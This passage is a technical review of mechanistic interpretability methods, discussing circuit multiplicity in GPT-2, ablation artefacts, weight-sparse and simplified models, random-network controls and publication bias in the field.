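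Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 reduced accuracy to 46 per cent, no better than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's edges were still in place. The second circuit evidently can't take over in the full network, so finding two circuits doesn't mean that GPT-2 contains two independent mechanisms. A trained mask might also assemble a circuit that can do the task but that the network doesn't normally rely on.

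The circuits also shared a small core. Across 20 searches, 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Those 11 alone were over 90 per cent accurate, and three of them alone were 87 per cent accurate. Removing the three from the other circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52 per cent. Chen and colleagues could avoid all three only by splitting the prompts by the order of the names and finding a circuit for each order. Whether the core is indispensable therefore depends on whether the two name orders count as one task or two.

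The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how closely they have to match the network. Chen and colleagues ran another mask-training method with two goals. When the circuits only had to choose correctly between two names, which is an easy standard to meet, the least similar pair had an overlap of 6 per cent. When they had to reproduce the network's predictions for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 34 per cent. Some of the additional shared edges may have nothing to do with choosing the name, but a strict standard clearly leaves less room for the circuits to differ.

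### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also argue that many circuits must exist because there are so many sets of edges. Suppose each edge has a fixed effect on the output, which we can write as a list of D numbers covering every prompt and every logit of interest. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' lists. Let each circuit have k edges out of E, let no number be larger than B, and round the results to steps of size δ. The number of different results is at most

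(⌈2kB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable effects, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. With 20 edges, there are 184,756 ways to choose a circuit of 10. If B is 1 and δ is 0.01, an effect measured as a single number has at most 2,001 distinguishable values, so many circuits must have nearly the same effect. If the effect is measured as two numbers, there are about four million possible results, which is more than the number of circuits, so this argument no longer guarantees that any two circuits match.

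The proof then shows that if enough circuits have the same rounded result, two of them must overlap very little. It also uses the fact that the answer stays the same if each logit changes by less than half the margin between the two highest logits.

The proof is hard to extend to many prompts because each one increases D. It counts the outputs of whole heads and MLPs as edges, which gives 156 for GPT-2 small. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits with 78 edges, more than with any other number of edges. If each number can take 1,000 values, this guarantees a match on at most 15 numbers, far fewer than a test with hundreds of prompts would need. Counting all 32,491 edges gives far more circuits, but the argument still requires each edge to have the same effect whichever other edges are present, which is doubtful when a search removes most of the network.

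The counting argument also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and they could agree by making the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues separately assume that both circuits stay close to the full network. The argument makes it plausible that large networks have many working circuits, but the experiments are much better evidence.

### Circuits that are not interchangeable

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports that the circuits for a task don't all do the same job, so it matters more which one a search returns. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for circuits for the same name task, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published work. The combinations varied the scoring method, the ablation, the counterfactual prompts, the performance measure, the size threshold, the wording and the sample of prompts.

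Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. Fixed rules then turned each circuit into a short statement of where the computation happens and how many components it involves. These statements were meant for the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires. When two circuits were chosen at random, their statements differed 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement was that the computation happens in many components in the early layers, and the next most common was that it happens in a few components in the late layers.

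Much of this disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by whether they were mainly in early, middle or late layers, disagreement fell to 27 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The searches do find something real about GPT-2, but the researcher's settings still strongly influence which layers it appears to be in.

Mahale then checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but circuits with unrelated errors would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

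κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score was 0.015, which Mahale takes as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

That conclusion is too strong for these data. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were right about 51 per cent of the time. Two circuits that answer at random will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism GPT-2 uses. The largest circuits were about 95 per cent accurate and agreed on 92 per cent of prompts, when chance would give about 90.5 per cent. Their kappa therefore depends on a few errors that the ablation itself could have caused. The low kappa mainly shows that some accepted settings return circuits that can't do the task.

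The performance measure probably explains why so many poor circuits passed. More than half of the surviving circuits were tested for comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, and almost no candidates failed this test. Of the candidates tested for sufficiency, which measures how well a circuit works alone, 78 per cent failed. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, used one method throughout and obtained circuits that mostly kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. In the larger models, their circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts, but the researchers did not correct these figures for chance. Two circuits that are each 90 per cent accurate would agree on 82 per cent of prompts by chance.

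### When two ablations disagree

A component can also seem to matter because of how researchers remove it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B on questions about which of two cities is a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the 12 neurons were close to additive, and the same group mattered for new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons look like a small mechanism for recalling capitals.

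But replacing these neurons' activations with their activations on other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing them had removed a steady signal the model needs, rather than information about any particular capital. The knockouts of Llama's arithmetic neurons also used zeros, but the loss of a steady signal is a less likely explanation there, because removing neurons with a given label hurt performance more on sums that fit the label.

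Yavuz's other experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The final answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character into the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama 3.2 1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma 3 1B. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

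Because the group had only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets, and a few neurons were often enough to change the answer. Among the questions where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model had been unsure (a margin below 4), but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, but it makes sense that more subsets can change an answer that was already close to changing. The existence of several sufficient groups may therefore reflect the question more than how the network is organised.

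### Separating the possibilities

Before comparing circuits for two kinds of input, researchers need to know how much circuits vary within one kind. They can measure this by repeating the search on new prompts of that kind. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. This is practical for small models, since the team's 75 searches took about 736 GPU hours, or roughly ten hours each.

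Running each circuit on the other's prompts, with only its selected edges intact, helps show whether the differences between the circuits matter. If both circuits work, the network probably uses the same mechanism for both kinds of input. If neither works, but circuits from repeated searches within each kind do transfer to each other's prompts, there are probably two mechanisms. If only one works, the researcher should try again with circuits of equal size and prompts of similar difficulty. This test can also expose a mixture of mechanisms hidden in a single circuit, but only if the researcher splits the prompts by which mechanism they use. Automatic grouping is still unreliable, so researchers mostly have to guess which differences between prompts might matter and search each set separately.

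For claims about particular components, Yavuz recommends using activations from comparable prompts and random neurons for comparison. Yavuz also recommends reporting the model's original margin and the sizes of the subsets that are enough to change the answer. An effect that appears only when activations are set to zero is weak evidence that a component carries information about the question.

Mahale proposes a broader stability report, in which researchers list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, run all of them and publish the share that leads to the most common conclusion. For the name task in GPT-2 small, that share was 41 per cent, while Mahale's most lenient standard requires 80 per cent. The share depends on which settings are listed, and including those that return ten-edge circuits with chance accuracy will make almost any conclusion look unstable. Researchers should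 therefore discard circuits that can't do the task before reporting how far the rest agree.

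## Simplified models that are easier to read than the originals

Researchers often study a simplified substitute for a network. They may test a circuit with everything else ablated, replace an MLP with a transcoder, keep only a few dimensions of each activation, or train a new network that is meant to be readable from the start. Their findings apply to the original only if the substitute reaches its answers in the same way, which it may not do even when the answers match. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread uses a toy problem about absolute values to show how a transcoder can use a different mechanism from the original network.

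### Substitutes that match only on familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about simplified models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained models seemed to follow a recognisable procedure, in which the first attention layer works out the nesting depth and the second uses it to find the right bracket. They were almost always right on new bracket patterns and about 75 per cent accurate on nesting deeper than in training.

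The two vectors whose dot product gives an attention head's score are the query, q, at the current position and the key, k, at the earlier one. The team simplified the second layer in three ways:

- keep only the directions in which queries and keys vary most across 1,000 training strings
- replace each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster
- give all the attention to the highest-scoring position

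If the columns of V are the directions kept, the first method changes the score from qᵀk to

qᵀVVᵀk

Simplification removes a direction that barely varies in the training strings, even if the model relies on it for other kinds of strings. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but it often differed on unfamiliar ones, which the original still got right. Clustering had a similar effect.

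Giving all the attention to one position had the opposite effect on deeply nested strings, where the simplified model did slightly better than the original. Suppose the correct bracket gets 40 per cent of the attention and three brackets of another type get 20 per cent each. The wrong type then gets 60 per cent in total, so the original model may predict it. The simplified model gives all its attention to the correct bracket and predicts the right type.

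Simplifying a model by keeping only a few dimensions can make a general procedure look like a heuristic that works only on familiar patterns, while sharpening the model's attention can make an unreliable procedure look exact.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They reduced the dimensions of one attention head at a time and considered only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models matched the original better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. This gap was larger for predictions that need an exact procedure, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and keywords. In one model, simplifying one head lowered agreement with the original on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in another language.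 That head seems to perform the same copying operation as the heads in the Pythia study. The team suggests that predicting repeated names and brackets depends on precise attention, while a model can use several local clues to predict a keyword.

Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the bracket type. The models were small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger errors.

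### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself simpler in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell gradually during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, limits how many features are active at once but not how many connections they have.

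The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. To find a circuit, they trained an on/off switch for every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream). Training the switches minimised

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets the price of a node. Nodes that were switched off stayed at their average activation over the training data. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about e^(−0.15), or 86 per cent.

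At any given loss, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits from an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

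A readable circuit can still carry out a heuristic. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and comparing the average to a threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The team therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full model did so with nothing ablated, which is good evidence for the circuit. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

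Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the best models. Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Increasing the model size improves both circuit size and ability, but the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes having to train a new model as a downside that researchers accept in return for very clean circuits.

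To try to explain an existing dense model, the team also trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second experiment, on line endings, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but they don't show that the dense model contains the sparse model's circuit.

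### Circuits that the full model does not use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, the advantage was smaller, and one of the three sparse models had none. Drori also presented four lines of evidence that the circuits can misrepresent the model.

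First, the search found a circuit for a nonsense task. Prompts such as "when leo went to the woods," should continue with "he", but Drori set the target to "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95 per cent accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the search partly distinguishes the two, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for a task the model never performs.

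The second problem was that the pruned circuit left out a step. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit for the real pronoun task, the same head attends equally to every token, and the circuit still gets the answer because the remaining nodes respond almost only to names.

Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned circuit than in the full model. In one pruned circuit, a node identified questions and lowered the score for a question mark, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. A researcher who labelled the node from the pruned circuit would give it a role it doesn't have in the full model.

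Finally, circuits often failed on prompts slightly different from those used to find them. After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right pronoun is "him", because it should match the first name, Leo. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these found that shortcut. The shortcut always fails when both names have the same gender, but the full model was right on 81 per cent of such prompts. In these cases, the search produced a circuit that used a heuristic, although the model itself mostly followed the general rule.

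Pruning can create new behaviour by removing contributions that normally cancel. Suppose one node adds 4 to the score for "is" and another subtracts 4. Together they have no effect, but a circuit that keeps only the first will strongly favour "is". Rescaling can also contribute to new behaviour. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before computing the final scores, so when pruning shrinks the stream, this step enlarges whatever is left. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They did better on same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another, so this correction is not enough.

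One commenter on the post called the evidence about changed roles "very crisp" but was surprised that setting nodes to zero had given smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, having generally found the opposite. Drori had used zeros because they gave smaller circuits, and later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Since Gao and colleagues used averages, the experiments are better evidence about what this kind of search can do than about any particular OpenAI circuit. Drori also says that the experiments don't count against training sparse models.

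Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. A circuit passes this test if performance holds up when a researcher gives each supposedly irrelevant node its activation from random text and swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing. Another commenter on Drori's post proposed keeping the chosen nodes and letting an optimiser decide which of the others to ablate to maximise the loss. In the example above, the optimiser would restore the node that subtracts 4, and the circuit for "is" would fail.

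### Is the network itself simpler?

A small circuit can come from a network that really is simpler, or from a search that leaves too much out. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuit searches altogether and studied single weights. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing them. They then restored the weight only where the rule held and measured

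recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the rule holds leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, recovery is 0.9. To pass, a rule needed a recovery of at least 0.75 and could apply to no more than half of all tokens. Restoring the weight where the rule didn't hold also had to recover at most 0.25.

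In a sparse model from Drori's project, 21 per cent of the nonzero weights passed on the text used to write the rules, compared with 13 per cent in a dense model of the same design. When the rules had to work reliably on new text, the pass rate fell to 9.6 per cent for the sparse model and 1.5 per cent for the dense one. The OpenAI sparse model's pass rate on new text was 15 per cent. This is good evidence that sparse training makes the network itself more readable, although most nonzero weights still failed.

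The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most of them check only one or two neighbouring tokens, so this method would tend to describe even an exact algorithm as a collection of local cues. For example, one neuron that detects numbers has separate input weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, but the neuron as a whole has a simpler description.

Pruning weights from a finished network doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from an image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. The remaining weights fell into more distinct groups, and circuits for recognising particular classes contained about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer. When every circuit had to match its own model equally well, the pruned models' circuits contained slightly more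 nodes, about 15.6 to 15.9 per cent of the network compared with 15.0 per cent before pruning. Those circuits could look smaller if there was no limit on the rescaling that Drori identified.

The same objection applies in part to the OpenAI result, because Gao and colleagues counted edges, and almost any group of nodes in a sparse model has few edges between them. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, so the counting method probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Zhang suggests that a network can organise its computation around sparse connections if it has them during training, whereas later pruning disrupts a computation that is already organised differently. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same image classifier both ways.

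A simplified network can keep every part of a known circuit and still not work as before. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed the 30 per cent of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest weights. All 26 attention heads in the known circuit for completing a sentence with "Mary" remained, but the heads that normally promote the right name now promoted the wrong one, and accuracy fell to 17.7 per cent. Yet by a standard measure of text prediction, this model was less damaged than one with heads removed at random.

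### Networks with random weights as a control

A method may also find structure that has nothing to do with what a network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using a standard analysis, they found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they had run many comparisons without correcting for chance.

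Méloux and colleagues randomized all the weights of BERT, an older language model, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A random network can still give different words different vectors, so its activations retain information about which words a review contains. The probe can learn from that information even though the network is untrained.

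The remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level if even one copy does as well as the trained network.

Probes for sentiment on the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than on the random copies at any layer. Their accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment, though it may have. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, probes for the locations of places beat the random copies in the final layers, even though those copies kept the trained word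 vectors.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a method that mostly passes this kind of control. The method looks for features in a model's raw dimensions and uses a detection threshold of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. In untrained versions of three language models, it found 0, 0 and 11 of 175 features. But the untrained models' average scores were 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 after training, so between a third and a half of the improvement over chance was present without training.

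Passing the control shows only that a finding depends on training, and Méloux and colleagues call this test "a very low bar". They also cite work in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal methods produced plausible explanations of random networks, so studies that use interventions need the control too.

### Choosing the right check

These checks can catch different mistakes:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
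|---|---|---|
| Ablate everything outside the circuit | A circuit that can't do the task | A circuit that does the task in a different way from the network |
| Ablate only the circuit | A circuit the network doesn't need | Wrong descriptions of what its parts do |
| Search for a circuit for a nonsense task | A search that can build behaviour the network lacks | Whether a particular circuit for a real task is genuine |
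| Compare activations before and after pruning | Nodes whose role has changed | Steps that the circuit leaves out |
| Test the substitute on new kinds of input | A substitute that generalises differently | Differences on inputs nobody thought to try |
| Repeat the analysis with random weights | A finding that doesn't depend on training | Whether the network uses what the method found |

Testing on new kinds of input is the most direct way to tell whether a network uses a heuristic or an algorithm, but the researcher has to test the full network as well as the simplified model. Drori's shortcut circuit fails on same-gender prompts, and we can tell that the heuristic came from the search only because the full model succeeds on those prompts. The bracket circuit fails on long lists, but so does the full model.

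## Which tasks get studied and which results get published

None of these checks can correct for studies that nobody ran or published. Researchers choose which tasks to study and which prompts to keep, and then they and their reviewers choose which finished studies get published. A preference for tidy results at any of these points would make clean algorithms look more common than they are, even if every published finding were correct.

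### How much selection can matter

Suppose researchers study 100 mechanisms, of which 20 are clean algorithms and 80 are messy collections of heuristics. If they publish 80 per cent of the clean results and 10 per cent of the messy ones, the literature will contain 16 clean results and 8 messy ones. Two thirds of the published results will be clean, although only a fifth of the mechanisms are.

If c is the true share of clean mechanisms, and p and q are the publication rates for clean and messy results, the share of published cases that are clean is

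cp / (cp + (1 − c)q)

The calculation is simpler with odds. The true odds of a clean mechanism are 1 to 4, and clean results are eight times as likely to be published, so the published odds are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. The bias depends only on the ratio of the two publication rates, so rates of 8 and 1 per cent would produce the same bias in a much smaller literature.

Other assumptions give very different results (all figures in per cent):

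| Truly clean | Clean results published | Messy results published | Published cases that are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 10 | 67 |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 33 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| 50 | 80 | 10 | 89 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 8 |

The last row represents a preference for surprising results. If most readers expect a network to have learned an algorithm, papers that find none or that overturn a well-known clean account may be easier to publish. This selection would make networks look messier than they are.

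The true share of clean cases cannot be inferred from the published cases alone. If two thirds of published cases are clean, the true share could be 20 per cent (if clean results are eight times as likely to appear), 67 per cent (if there is no selection) or 86 per cent (if messy results are three times as likely to appear).

Several weak preferences can also combine into a strong one. If the choice of tasks, the choice of prompts and the decision to publish each double the odds of a clean result, together they multiply the odds by eight, as in the first row.

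The choice of prompts can do more harm, because it can change a study's conclusion. Suppose that dropping inconvenient prompts makes a quarter of the 80 messy mechanisms look clean. Researchers then have 40 clean-looking results and 60 messy ones, and at the original rates they publish 32 of the clean-looking results and 6 of the messy ones. As a result, 84 per cent of the published papers report a clean algorithm, and half of those are wrong.

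### Choosing tasks

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper complains that much of the field's progress has come from "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers study what is easiest to interpret, often with cherry-picked models and tasks. Casper worries that this encourages people to think networks generally learn short programs, when they may often just interpolate between training examples.

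The much-studied task of completing a sentence with "Mary" shows how studying a narrow task can produce a tidy explanation. The published explanation of how GPT-2 small does this has three steps: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Casper points out that this rule fails on a slightly different story. Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model has to name the person Bob gives roller skates to. Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so the rule gives Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly predicts Charlie. The three steps describe how the model completes one sentence template, and leave out whatever else it uses to predict who receives something.

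Casper set two challenges to get a sample of tasks that the people doing the interpreting had not picked. Each challenge was to recover the secret rule used to label a small network's training data. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, the second with reservations.

The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups by their distance from one image. Very close and very distant images belonged in one group, and those in between in the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had learned detectors and "anti-detectors" for that image, and put anything that triggered either kind in the first group. Casper counts this as a clear success because nobody had selected the network for having a neat solution.

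The second network was a one-layer transformer that labeled pairs of numbers, x and y. The rule for the correct label added and subtracted points according to which side of several boundaries the pair fell on, and according to the remainder when x^1.5, rounded down, is divided by 8. The sign of the total decided the label. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but did not recover the rule, and argued that doing so from the network would not be feasible. The network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby ones. It had learned the repeating part of the rule well, and its mistakes were near the curved boundaries.

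The second case is a useful counterexample because the network apparently didn't learn the secret rule, even though the rule takes only a few lines of code. But two networks are too few to show how often this happens, and Casper's choice of the second rule wasn't neutral, because one of the main points of the challenge was to demonstrate that such rules are hard to recover.

A commenter on Casper's post defended toy problems because they need less investment, more people can work on them, and they let researchers isolate one part of a difficulty and make progress on it. The commenter said they are especially useful for new methods that don't yet work well enough to justify a large project, and that researchers can discard the solutions that fail to scale. Casper replied that toy problems, cherry-picking and a lack of scalability had all helped make the field relatively unproductive.

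A toy problem with a known answer, such as modular addition, is useful for testing whether a method works, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often networks learn algorithms, since researchers often pick the task because they can already write the algorithm down.

The benchmark MIB partly addresses this. Mueller and colleagues included the name task and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and two other tasks because researchers had not. One asks multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer in the prompt, and the other uses school science questions. The team explains that when everyone studies the same tasks, methods can improve on a narrow set of inputs without improving elsewhere, so new tasks help check whether earlier progress was real. For the same reason, the private test set for the name task uses names and objects that do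 not appear in the public data. The team cites a few earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, so the new tasks were not entirely new. MIB compares methods for locating mechanisms, so a good score on a new task doesn't show whether the mechanism is an algorithm.

The team also says that a model should generally be able to do a task well before anyone analyses how. This is sensible, but it means that the choice of model limits which tasks can be studied. GPT-2 small completes 92 per cent of the name prompts correctly, but scores at most 9 per cent on addition, subtraction and both kinds of multiple-choice question. Mueller and colleagues say that the name task has been studied so much because even small models are good at it.

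Gurnee and colleagues, who studied line-breaking in Haiku, recommend choosing behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have crisp mechanisms. They also recommend preferring tasks that are common in the training data to tasks that seem natural to people. This is probably good advice for finding a mechanism. But if they are right, published case studies are crisp partly because they cover well-practised tasks, and we should expect rougher mechanisms where models are mediocre. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a tidy finding, since Llama 3 8B was very good at the additions for which researchers reported a bag of heuristics.

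### Choosing prompts

Researchers often drop the prompts that a model gets wrong, as in the neuron study of Llama's arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic also dropped easy cases when they tested how well an 18-layer model still predicts text after a transcoder replaces its MLPs. To filter out "boring" tokens, they kept only cases where the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident. The two versions agreed on the top prediction in half of these cases. Dropping errors probably biases findings toward clean algorithms, but dropping confident predictions could bias them either way, because a model may be confident about a memorised phrase or about a calculation it does reliably.

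They also chose their case studies selectively, avoiding behaviours that depend mainly on where the model attends, which their graphs can't explain. In many such cases they found the graphs "essentially useless". For example, Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally" because "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier in the text. The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. When Haiku picks option B, 1945, for the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that it copied the letter B but not how it identified the right option. Multiple-choice questions are also among the tasks that MIB included because they were understudied. Some tasks may stay understudied partly because the available tools reveal so little about them.

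Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as success cases that show certain mechanisms exist, and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of the tools. Even if every mechanism in the successful quarter were a clean algorithm, the share of clean algorithms across all the prompts could be anywhere from about 25 to 100 per cent. But the successful quarter also includes addition, which the team describes as a set of heuristics, so the selection favours mechanisms the tools can display, whether or not they are clean.

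Some of the successes are also less uniform than a short summary implies. The team found that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often represents candidate words for the end of the second line before it starts that line. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or Haiku may not always plan.

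In another example, Haiku links Dallas to Austin through Texas, as Llama does, and replacing the Texas features with California ones makes it answer Sacramento. The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues report both but concentrate on the two steps. They also largely set aside "boring" circuits, such as features that indicate only that a prompt is about numbers. These circuits are necessary for the answer but don't explain how the model selects it.

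The team labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of altering them. This precaution prevents researchers from adjusting their labels to fit the results, but it doesn't address any bias in which cases they chose.

### Studies that never appear

Nobody seems to have measured publication bias in mechanistic interpretability directly, which would require a list of the studies that researchers began, including the ones they abandoned. Reviewers of the field complain about selection, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka warn of "cherry-picked" achievements without broader evaluation, but they don't estimate how large the bias is.

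Other fields have better evidence about which results get published. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. The share of positive results was 96 per cent in 152 ordinary papers and 44 per cent in 71 Registered Reports. Some of the gap may come from researchers using Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, but the gap is very large. For *It must be very hard to publish null results* (2026), Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles. Of the articles that used statistics, fewer than 2 per cent reported only null findings in their abstracts.

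An example closer to interpretability is the use of machine learning to solve equations that describe fluids. A review of 82 articles, also cited in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, found that 93 per cent of them claimed to beat traditional methods, but 79 per cent of those claims relied on weak comparisons. The reviewers concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning does worse.

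These rates don't carry over directly to the question of heuristics and algorithms, because a bag of heuristics is a positive finding, with neurons to label and interventions to run. The closest thing to a null result is a study that ends without an explanation, which is probably the hardest kind to publish. Suppose that of 100 mechanisms, 20 are clean, 30 are messy, and 50 are ones researchers can't explain. If half of the explained cases are published and none of the others are, there will be 10 clean papers and 15 messy ones. The published papers will have the same ratio of clean to messy results as the explained cases, but readers won't know that half the attempts failed.

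*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports the results of all 141 hypotheses it tested about geometric structure in networks trained on biological data. About 70 were clearly negative and 30 inconclusive. Another 40 leaned positive, but only about 27 of those passed the main control, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest one. A paper that reported only the 40 would have made the project look far more successful. With 141 tests at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about seven would be significant by chance even if no hypothesis were true. The study shows how much a single project's results could be skewed by selective reporting, but not how often other researchers report selectively.

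### Audits of finished work

Several groups audited interpretability research in 2026. They examined how researchers carry out and describe their work, so their audits provide only indirect evidence about which tasks get studied and which results get published.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an automated evaluator that reads a project's report, runs its code and tries to reproduce the results. Of the 30 research outputs it evaluated, more than 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the evidence didn't support.

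The first figure sounds worse than it is. People produced only 10 of the 30 outputs. AI agents produced the other 20, half of them replications of known results and half answers to open questions. A failure could be as minor as a missing software package. Checks on whether the code ran properly failed 60 per cent of the time on average, while checks on whether the results replicated failed 13 per cent of the time. The evaluator also ran three times, and a single failed run counted as a failure. If its mistakes were independent, an evaluator that wrongly failed 2 per cent of checks would, over three runs of 11 reproducibility checks, find fault with about half of all flawless projects.

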